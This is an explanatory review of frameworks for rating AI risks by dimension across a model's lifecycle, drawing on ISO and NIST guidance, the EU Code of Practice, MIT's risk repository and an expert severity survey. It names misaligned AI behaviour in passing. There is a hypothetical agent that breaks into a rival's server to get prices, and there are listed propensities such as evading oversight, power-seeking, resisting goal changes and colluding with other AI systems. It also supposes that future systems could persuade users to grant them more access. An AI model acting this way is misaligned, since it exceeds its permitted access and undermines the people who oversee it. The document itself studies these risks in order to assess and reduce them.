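# Multidimensional frameworks for assessing AI risks across development stages

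## What risk, harm and development stage mean in AI assessment

In a multidimensional framework for AI risk, an assessor rates an AI model, or a danger arising from it, on several attributes and keeps the ratings separate. For example, one rating might cover how much the model could help someone build a weapon, and another how well its safeguards work. Assessors repeat the ratings as the model moves from planning to release and eventually retirement. AI companies, standards bodies and governments all work with such frameworks, and much of the vocabulary comes from older work on product safety and corporate risk management. Two of the central words, "risk" and "evaluation", each have two current meanings, so this section starts with definitions.

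### From hazard to harm

The plainest definitions come from product safety, in *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be.

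*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a chain from hazard to event to consequence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin places the hazard in the model's capability because the same knowledge also serves medical research and may never hurt anyone, but acknowledges some subjectivity in this choice. If a model knows enough biology to help someone make a pathogen, another analyst could call the pathogen the hazard and the model a "risk source", the broader term for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Chin's choice is still practical because the leading developers already test their models' capabilities.

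In the ISO/IEC guide, likelihood depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the pathogen, exposure is roughly the number of people with bad intentions who can get useful answers from the model. The hazardous event is one of them making and releasing the pathogen, and the last factor covers things like vaccines and hospital care. A filter that blocks dangerous questions reduces exposure, and a stock of vaccine limits the damage. Both lower the risk, but the hazard stays the same because neither changes the model's capabilities. A frightening capability result and a modest risk estimate can therefore both be correct.

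The definition leaves open what "combination" means. Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing 10 people and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 100,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives one expected death a year in both cases, yet a government would be very unlikely to treat the two alike. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) nonetheless want developers to state the risk they will tolerate as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a numerical probability attached to a scenario described in words.

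A second definition of risk comes from ISO 31000, a standard that any organisation can use to manage any sort of risk. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. If a company's objective is to launch a product by spring, a possible delay is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under the product-safety definition, because nobody would get hurt. In their guidance for AI, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), ISO and IEC acknowledge that the two definitions conflict and that this often causes confusion.

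The EU's AI Act uses the narrow sense, and *Article 3* (European Commission) again defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a middle position. It defines risk as an event's probability combined with the size of its consequences, which may be positive. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take the structure of their review from ISO 31000 and its content mainly from the product-safety guide, because they see protecting human life as the main objective for the most capable AI. That priority seems right for weapons and sabotage.

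The meaning of harm has widened. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole alongside risks to public health, safety and public security. Harm to rights or society is harder to count than injuries, and severity ratings for it rely more on judgement.

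The standards bodies ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. They prefer that people use the word "safe" less, because the public tends to understand it as protection from all hazards, and every product carries some. For example, they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". On this view, a claim that an AI model is safe is incomplete until someone states how much residual risk they will tolerate.

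### Models, systems and tests

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with its tools, safeguards, interface and users. The AI Act's recitals (artificialintelligenceact.eu) make the same distinction, stating that a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

The weapons example shows why the separation matters. A would-be attacker gets little from the biology-trained model if it is behind a chat window with strict filters. If the filters are removed and the same model is connected to laboratory software, the likelihood of harm changes. Samwald and colleagues compromise by covering only models in their chapter but asking providers to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect how well safeguards work. They also judge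 a model's risk across all its versions, including those with few or no safeguards, so the rating can depend most on a version that customers never use.

Testing a capability is a much smaller task than assessing a risk. A test might ask a model questions about laboratory technique and record the share it answers correctly. A score of 80% is evidence about the hazard, but the risk also depends on who would misuse the model, whether they could obtain materials, and how many people would suffer if they succeeded. Samwald and colleagues divide the assessment of severe risks into identifying them, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Testing the model is one of five elements of the analysis, along with gathering information that does not depend on the model, modelling how harm could occur, estimating the risk, and monitoring the model once it is on the market.

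The word "evaluation" has two meanings here. AI researchers usually use it to mean testing a model. In the ISO/IEC guide, risk evaluation is the later step of determining whether the risk is tolerable. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that it has completed its evaluations before anyone has begun to determine whether the risk is tolerable.

### The stages of a model's life

Frameworks cut up the life of a model in different ways, but six stages cover most of them:

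1. Planning: the developer decides what to build, with what data and how much computing power.
2. Training: the network learns from data, first in a long general run called pre-training and then in further rounds that shape its behaviour.
3. Internal use: the company's own staff put the model to work, often before any outsider has access.
4. Release: customers or the public gain access, either through the developer's servers or by downloading the model itself.
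5. Operation after release: people use the model, sometimes in ways nobody foresaw, while the developer monitors it, updates it and responds to incidents.
6. Retirement: the developer withdraws the model.

Some lists use broader stages. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), for instance, groups safeguards under training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Sources also differ on where the lifecycle begins. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), risk management ideally starts with planning and design. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission counts a general-purpose model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. This excludes the planning stage that NIST includes.

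Retirement is also hard to define. For Samwald and colleagues, monitoring continues until the developer stops making the model available on the market. But if people have downloaded the model, their copies remain after that date, so the hazard continues.

Development stage matters because a risk rating reflects the system at the time it was assessed. NIST cautions that risk measured early in the lifecycle may differ from risk measured later, since some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts. Laboratory results may also differ from results in real use. If a different company deploys the model, it may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the original developer never considered.

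### Multidimensional and standardised

A dimension is one attribute that an assessor rates separately from the others. A framework is multidimensional if it keeps these ratings separate instead of combining them, and the full set of ratings is called a profile. A framework is standardised if its definitions and procedure are fixed, so that different assessors' results can be compared. People often want both properties, but a framework can have either one without the other.

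Chin's paper describes catastrophic risks on seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity (human or AI), polarity (one agent or several), linearity, reach and order (direct or knock-on effects). It briefly explains each dimension and lists a few options, but gives no procedure for choosing among them. For example, Chin rates the reach of CBRN weapons risk as "internalized", which the paper defines as having consequences mainly for those directly involved in the activity. Most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in it, so a second assessor using the same definition could reasonably choose "externalized".

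The AI Act's computing threshold, by contrast, is a single number. Extra duties apply to a general-purpose model once its training has used more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. According to PPC Land, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and must document its estimate and method. Two engineers with the same training records and counting method should arrive at similar figures, but the figure gives no direct information about pathogens, safeguards or users. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

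Having both at once is difficult because every added dimension needs its own definition and measurement method. NIST reports no consensus yet on robust methods for measuring AI risk, and notes that developers and deployers may use measures that do not match. Samwald and colleagues ask for reproducible model tests, meaning that the same data, code and conditions should give consistent results. This standardises the test, but turning a test result into a risk rating still takes judgement, and two careful assessors can reach different ratings from the same result.

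### The documents that recur

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector, built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising it after the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

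ISO and IEC issued two AI standards in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance for organisations that develop, supply or use AI on managing the risks specific to it. It follows the clause structure of ISO 31000 and is meant for use alongside it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole, and ISO describes it as the first international standard to do this. Organisations can be certified against it, according to the British edition, BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023).

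Independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that the code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and it sets out an assessment process that covers a model's whole life.

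Frontier safety frameworks are developers' own policies on severe risks from their most capable models. They usually define levels of dangerous capability and matching safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the best-known early ones. Campos and colleagues count thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta and Zhipu.ai, that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own.

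Most of these documents take their sequence of steps from older risk management. Ziosi and colleagues summarise the steps as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and the EU Code follows nearly the same order. Older risk management fits current AI less closely than these shared steps suggest. Both ISO/IEC standards mainly address narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, so an assessor can begin from the system's intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating its misuse immature.

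The developers' own frameworks drew least on the risk management literature. Campos and colleagues found that the early ones generally neither built on it nor cited it, and that they lacked a well-defined risk tolerance. Without one, they argue, risk can keep rising as capabilities grow and safeguards become less adequate.

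## Dimensions that describe a risk

Before a company can state how much risk it will tolerate, it has to describe the risk. Besides a name, such as "biological attack", an assessor wants to know who would cause the harm, whether they would mean to, how fast it would spread, who would suffer and how badly. Researchers and regulators have proposed several sets of attributes for describing risks, some covering how a harm comes about and others how large it would be.

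### Seven attributes and their values

Chin describes how harms come about with seven dimensions. Each has two or three possible values, and most values come with suggested countermeasures.

| Dimension | What it describes | Values | Suggested countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Misuse or accident | Intentional; unintentional | Intentional: identity checks on customers, detection of misuse, stronger security. Unintentional: clearer accountability, analysis of why failures happened |
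| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent; incompetent | Competent: capability tests. Incompetent: work on making AI trustworthy |
| Entity | Where the risk comes from | Humans; AI; a combination | Humans: capability tests. AI: less autonomous designs, visibility into what AI agents do. Combination: frameworks for human-AI collaboration |
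| Polarity | One agent or the interaction of several | Single-agent; multi-agent | Multi-agent: maps of how agents interact, shared infrastructure for them |
| Linearity | A direct causal path, or feedback and cascades | Linear; non-linear | Linear: traditional risk management. Non-linear: analysis of the whole system, structural regulation |
| Reach | Who bears the consequences | Internalized (those involved); externalized (third parties) | Externalized: impact assessments, better incentives |
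| Order | Direct or knock-on effects | First-order; second-order or later | Second-order: evaluation in real-world use |

A model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is competent in this sense, while a medical model that misreads scans is incompetent. Linearity is based on Charles Perrow's Normal Accident Theory, which holds that small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can interact in unforeseen ways and make the whole system fail, even when each part seems to work. Chin's example is a global supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops that lead to collapse.

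Reach and order are easy to confuse. If automation causes mass unemployment and political unrest follows, the unrest is a second-order effect. Carbon emissions from a data centre harm outsiders directly, so they are externalized but first-order. Chin marks a dimension "variable" when it has no particular bearing on a risk.

### From ratings to countermeasures

Chin rates CBRN risk as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order, meaning that a person deliberately uses a capable model to do harm and the harm follows directly. Chin responds to the "intentional" rating with customer checks, misuse detection and tighter security around the model, and to "competent" and "human" with capability tests. The "linear" rating suggests that traditional risk management should work. Chin attaches no separate measures to the other three ratings. Still, the doubtful "internalized"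 rating affects the plan, because changing it to "externalized" would add impact assessments and rules that give companies a reason to avoid harming outsiders.

Gradual loss of control has a very different profile. In Chin's scenario, firms widely adopt AI systems that are good at many tasks, and people lose the jobs that supported them. Eventually they cannot afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. Nobody intends this and no single model causes it, so Chin rates the risk as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. Customer checks would achieve little because the customers are ordinary firms buying software for lawful purposes. Measures that fit these ratings better are clearer accountability, maps of how AI systems interact, and analysis of the economy or institution as a whole. Chin also expects little from measures aimed at the models themselves, since people want generally capable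 AI. Most of the work would fall to whoever manages AI's spread through society and ensures people's needs are met.

Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, briefly erased almost $1 trillion from US share values. Prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash took minutes but followed a years-long shift to automated trading. As Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their autonomy that day, so the episode supports the non-linear rating better than it supports the rest of the scenario.

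Chin's paper gives two versions of this profile. The detailed discussion lists competency and order as "variable", while the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". The framework advises developers to run capability tests for gradual loss of control if competency is "competent", but not if it is "variable". The paper gives no procedure for choosing values, so a reader cannot tell which version is right.

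### Cause, subject and speed

Entity and intent also appear in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue of 777 risks collected from 43 earlier classifications. One of its two taxonomies, the causal taxonomy, sorts risks by the entity that causes them (human or AI), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment). Each of these three also has the value "other", for sources that were unclear.

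Slattery and colleagues attributed 51% of the risks to AI and 34% to humans. They classified 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and most as arising after deployment. The team coded each risk as its source presented it, so these shares reflect what people write about rather than how often people or AI systems cause harm. For 27% of the risks, the source did not clearly specify intent, so an assessor could not choose between measures against misuse and accidents.

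The domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

An assessor can combine the two taxonomies. Within discrimination and toxicity, for example, the causal values distinguish a model that someone trained on toxic content from one that inadvertently shows such content to users. The original version had 23 subdomains, and none of the 43 source documents covered more than 16 of them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the catalogue has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks and has a 24th subdomain, multi-agent risks.

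Neither Chin nor the MIT team rates how fast a harm develops or whether anyone can undo it. Both attributes appear in Appendix 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that deals with systemic risks. These are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The appendix gives three essential characteristics: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale through the value chain. It then lists six contributing characteristics:

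- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

"Reach" here seems to mean how widely a model is used, whereas in Chin's framework it concerns who bears the consequences.

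A released pathogen plausibly has all six characteristics. It could spread before vaccines were ready, the deaths would be permanent, and one attacker might be enough. Gradual loss of control could be just as hard to reverse, but it lacks two of the six because it is slow and depends on decisions by thousands of firms. The appendix gives no scale or weights for the characteristics, so a provider that cared most about speed could rank slow social harm near the bottom.

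The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always consider, alongside CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Its definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It arguably doesn't cover a society that could switch its models off but depends on them too much to do so.

### Overlapping attributes

Rating dimensions separately is worth the effort only if the ratings provide different information. Linearity and reach do in Chin's framework, although it covers only six risks, because all four combinations occur: CBRN risk is linear and internalized, gradual loss of control is non-linear and internalized, environmental risk is linear and externalized, and geopolitical risk is non-linear and externalized.

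Other dimensions distinguish less between the risks. CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control have identical ratings for competency, polarity, linearity, reach and order, and differ only in intent and entity. None of the six risks is rated "incompetent", though a list with more everyday failures, such as misread scans, would use that rating often. Six cases are too few to be conclusive, but for catastrophic risks, seven ratings may hold little more information than four or five.

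The MIT taxonomies overlap as well. The subdomain for false or misleading information covers only what AI systems produce inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation belongs under malicious actors, so choosing either subdomain nearly determines the intent rating. Multi-agent interaction is a subject in the MIT scheme and a value on a dimension in Chin's, which makes it hard to translate ratings between the two.

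Some risks also need two values on the same dimension. Suppose a sales manager tells an AI agent to find out a rival's prices "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the rival's server. The manager never asked for a break-in but gave an instruction that invited one. Chin's entity dimension can record this as a combination of humans and AI. The intent dimension has no combined value, and "variable" would suggest that intent hardly matters here. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, the entity would probably be "other", which also covers risks with no specified cause, so the label would not show that two causes are known.

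A practical solution is to rate each step separately. The instruction comes from a human and is careless, which suggests a need for rules for users and clearer accountability. The break-in comes from an AI and is intentional in the MIT sense, because it was an expected result of pursuing the goal. This suggests a need for closer monitoring of agents. Chin's paper already provides a basis for rating steps separately, since it pairs each profile with a flowchart from hazard to harm. However, assessors would have to make more ratings and decide where one step ends and the next begins.

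### Severity and likelihood

None of these attributes describes how large or how probable a harm would be. The fullest attempt to rate both across many AI risks is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

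The survey covered the 24 MIT subdomains. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional AI-specific measures, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

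The levels covered ten kinds of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and violations of human and civil rights, of democratic norms, and of privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
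| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

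MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, published instructions that required experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. An expert's answer therefore depends heavily on whether the columns for different harms match in severity. In places they match badly, such as where the scale puts election interference on the same level as a loss of $10,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch at the top of the scale too, where a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial column also has a gap. Pilot testers thought $10 billion was too low for a catastrophe because some risks already cost more than that each year. The team raised the boundary to $100 billion, which left losses such as $50 billion without a level.

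Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
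| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

With pragmatic measures in place, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and inequality and power centralisation (11% each). No risk fell below 5%. The experts judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility for acting on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

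Mean severity is the average of five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by the points an expert gives each. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, which gives a mean of 2.55. The chance of at least substantial harm is 50%, the sum of the top three shares. The mean treats the levels as equally spaced, although the severe level alone runs from about a hundred deaths to a million. It can also hide the worst outcomes, because an expert who puts all 100 points on substantial harm produces the same mean of 3 as one who splits them equally between negligible and catastrophic. The full spread of points is more useful than the average, and collecting it is the survey's main strength.

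The catastrophe figures need more caution. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that worried experts may be more willing to take part. They found that their results were within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, but an error of that size could mean that a risk estimated at 10% is really 1%. The risks also overlap. An AI that helps someone build a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so readers cannot add the figures up. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the catastrophes always occurred together.

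All the experts were also asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th on that list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. One such concern may be psychological harm, which is missing from the ten categories even though the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence.

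### Harm that builds up slowly

Psychological harm does appear in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates past incidents on 13 categories of harm, each with the same five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories derive from work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which the survey also drew on. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, which a language model rates using reports in a public database. The ratings for each incident are kept separate, so a leak of medical records can be rated severe for privacy and negligible for physical harm. An expert's single answer in the survey would hide that difference.

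The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its *AI Incident Tracker* misses harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, because it rates individual incidents. An earlier version contained only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, yet the 34 experts who rated environmental harm in the survey gave it a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with pragmatic measures. They may have been too pessimistic. But even if they were right, a database of incidents would contain almost no trace of emissions from data centres, because these accumulate continuously.

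Other incident collections filter out slow harm in a similar way. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset of AI incidents from news reports and labelled them by entity, intent, time, risk level and domain. They count a report as an incident only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place, because they need these details to recognise when two articles describe the same event. They set other reports aside as general discussion, and an article about wages slowly falling across an industry would probably be among them.

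*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) points out that risks to individuals can become catastrophic when they accumulate or are correlated. Suppose a faulty model wrongly denies a $500 benefit to a million people. Each denial is a negligible financial loss on the MIT scale, but the total loss is $500 million, which is severe. The tracker may record one severe incident if a journalist uncovers the pattern, or a few negligible ones if nobody does. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* names severity and spread as two factors for future versions of its framework. Rating them separately would let an assessor record both the small loss per person and the very large number of people affected.

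Rating total harm over a fixed period, as the survey did, includes harm that builds up slowly, but it relies on judgement instead of recorded events. It also leads to higher ratings. For example, one expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the total would reach $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophe, in five years without any single disaster.

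A total also needs a baseline. Another expert described a statistical estimate of kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are. These patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting, perhaps dozens or hundreds of them a year. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or only the difference from the most plausible alternative, such as an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover. A few hundred deaths would be a severe harm, but if the patients would never have received the blood test, the added harm could be close to zero.

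## Dimensions that describe a model and its surroundings

To judge how likely an AI model is to contribute to a harm such as the release of a pathogen, an assessor has to rate the model and its surroundings: what the model can do, what it tends to do, what it has access to, who uses it, and how well its safeguards work. Rating the damage isn't enough, because a pathogen would do the same damage whichever model had helped to make it.

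### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is something a model can do when people fully draw out its abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a more exact definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The condition about trying matters because companies train models to refuse some requests, and a model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to explain it.

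A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. Suppose two models can both write a convincing false news story. If one does so whenever it would help it finish a task and the other almost never does, they have the same capability but different propensities.

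Affordances are the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Examples are internet access, permission to run code, and the ability to send instructions to other AI systems.

Appendix 1.3 of the EU Code lists possible sources of systemic risk under these three headings. The lists are not exhaustive, and the third also includes facts about a model's users and setting.

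| Heading | Entries in Appendix 1.3 | Usual way to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Offensive cyber operations; CBRN and other weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself; evading human oversight; replicating or improving itself; automating AI research; handling several media; using tools; controlling physical systems | Task tests |
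| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; inventing information; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them | Observed behaviour |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; exposure to theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of transparency; interactions with other AI systems; inappropriate use | Review of permissions and setting |

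In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said he had never seen such good taxonomies of these attributes. The taxonomies separate some things that people often confuse, such as skill with tools, which is a capability, and access to tools, which is an affordance.

Other entries are harder to separate. Autonomous operation is listed as a capability, but a model's degree of autonomy also appears among the affordances, under human oversight. Unreliable performance is listed as a propensity, but a model that often gets long division wrong arguably lacks the capability to do it. Two assessors using the same lists could therefore record the same finding under different headings.

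Frameworks also define the terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines a capability as an action that a system can carry out with its tools, such as running code, and affordances as the system's components and design. In the *Playbook*, permission to run code would be an affordance, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing "capability" ratings from different frameworks.

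### How assessors measure them

Task tests for capability often rely on a simple statistical model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them. The chance of success always rises with capability, and it is 50% when θ equals b. With a = 1, a model whose capability is two points above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time.

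The result also depends on elicitation, which is how hard the testers work to draw the ability out. The European Commission expects testers to be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it would have in use. Testers can also give the model more computing time, write better prompts or train it further. A test that allows one attempt and no search engine will underestimate what attackers could achieve with a search engine and a hundred attempts.

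Propensities need a different formula because too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless model would gamble on the $500, which is worth only $5 on average, and an overcautious one would take the $10. Success therefore requires a level of risk aversion between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In simplified form:

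P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the model's propensity, and A is a constant that raises the peak of the curve to 1. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

The team tested 12 language models on four propensities, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity they wrote about 250 easy questions, so that lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. They instructed the models to behave at each of seven levels from −3 to +3, then calculated the θ that best fitted the answers. In most cases the measured and instructed levels had a correlation of 0.9 or more. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, near the reckless end.

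These correlations suggest that the method measures something real. They also show how easily instructions can change a model's behaviour. A propensity rating therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and a customer who changes those instructions may need a new rating.

An assessor can check affordances by listing a system's tools and accounts and what each one permits. This is more certain than inferring a tendency from behaviour, but the list is out of date as soon as someone connects another tool. It can also miss indirect routes to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system with read-only access to a database can't change the records directly, but harm can still follow if people act on its output or if the output goes to another system with broader permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adds that future systems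 might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Some AI safety researchers describe a system by three broader properties: autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it performs them). A robotic lawn mower is easy to control, with high autonomy but little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also easy to control. It is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has neither autonomy nor generality.

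A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. Systems that combine high autonomy, intelligence and generality are the hardest to control, so reducing any one of these properties should help. Developers can confine an agent to a restricted environment (sandboxing), suppress its knowledge of dangerous subjects (machine unlearning), or use a less intelligent model when the task is easy.

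The scheme works well for loss of control but less well for other risks. The self-driving car could still hit a pedestrian, and a narrow model that designed toxins would be dangerous even with no autonomy. In the Code's terms, generality and intelligence describe the breadth and strength of a model's capabilities, while autonomy combines capability with affordance. The scheme omits propensity, so it cannot distinguish a general, capable agent that follows instructions from an equally capable one that resists them.

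Several researchers have divided autonomy into levels. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose five as part of a plan for deciding who may use which AI systems:

- Level 0: the system only responds to direct prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a human confirms their use.
- Level 2: it carries out plans with several steps and human checkpoints.
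- Level 3: it operates for long periods with delegated authority over external actions.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or modify its own deployment.

Toh and Jain argue that levels 3 and 4 should push a system towards the strictest access rules even if its capabilities are modest, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any misuse or malfunction. But the levels give little information about which actions the system can take. A language-model agent that ran an office's heating unattended would be at level 3, although it could do little more damage than the lawn mower. The scale also combines the amount of human supervision with the system's powers. An agent that starts sub-agents but waits for approval at every checkpoint fits both level 2 and level 4.

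Other scales put the same system in a different place. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels of driving automation. It ranges from systems that can do a single automated task to those that can do every task without oversight. The heating agent seems to belong at the bottom. *Defining AI Agents* also notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure how much a system could do alone, which may be very different from how much its users let it do.

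### Access and persistence

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid some of this confusion by separating five attributes of a system that acts on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Access is close to what the Code calls affordance. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a plan fails. It would probably count as a capability under the Code, whose list of capabilities includes long-term planning and strategising.

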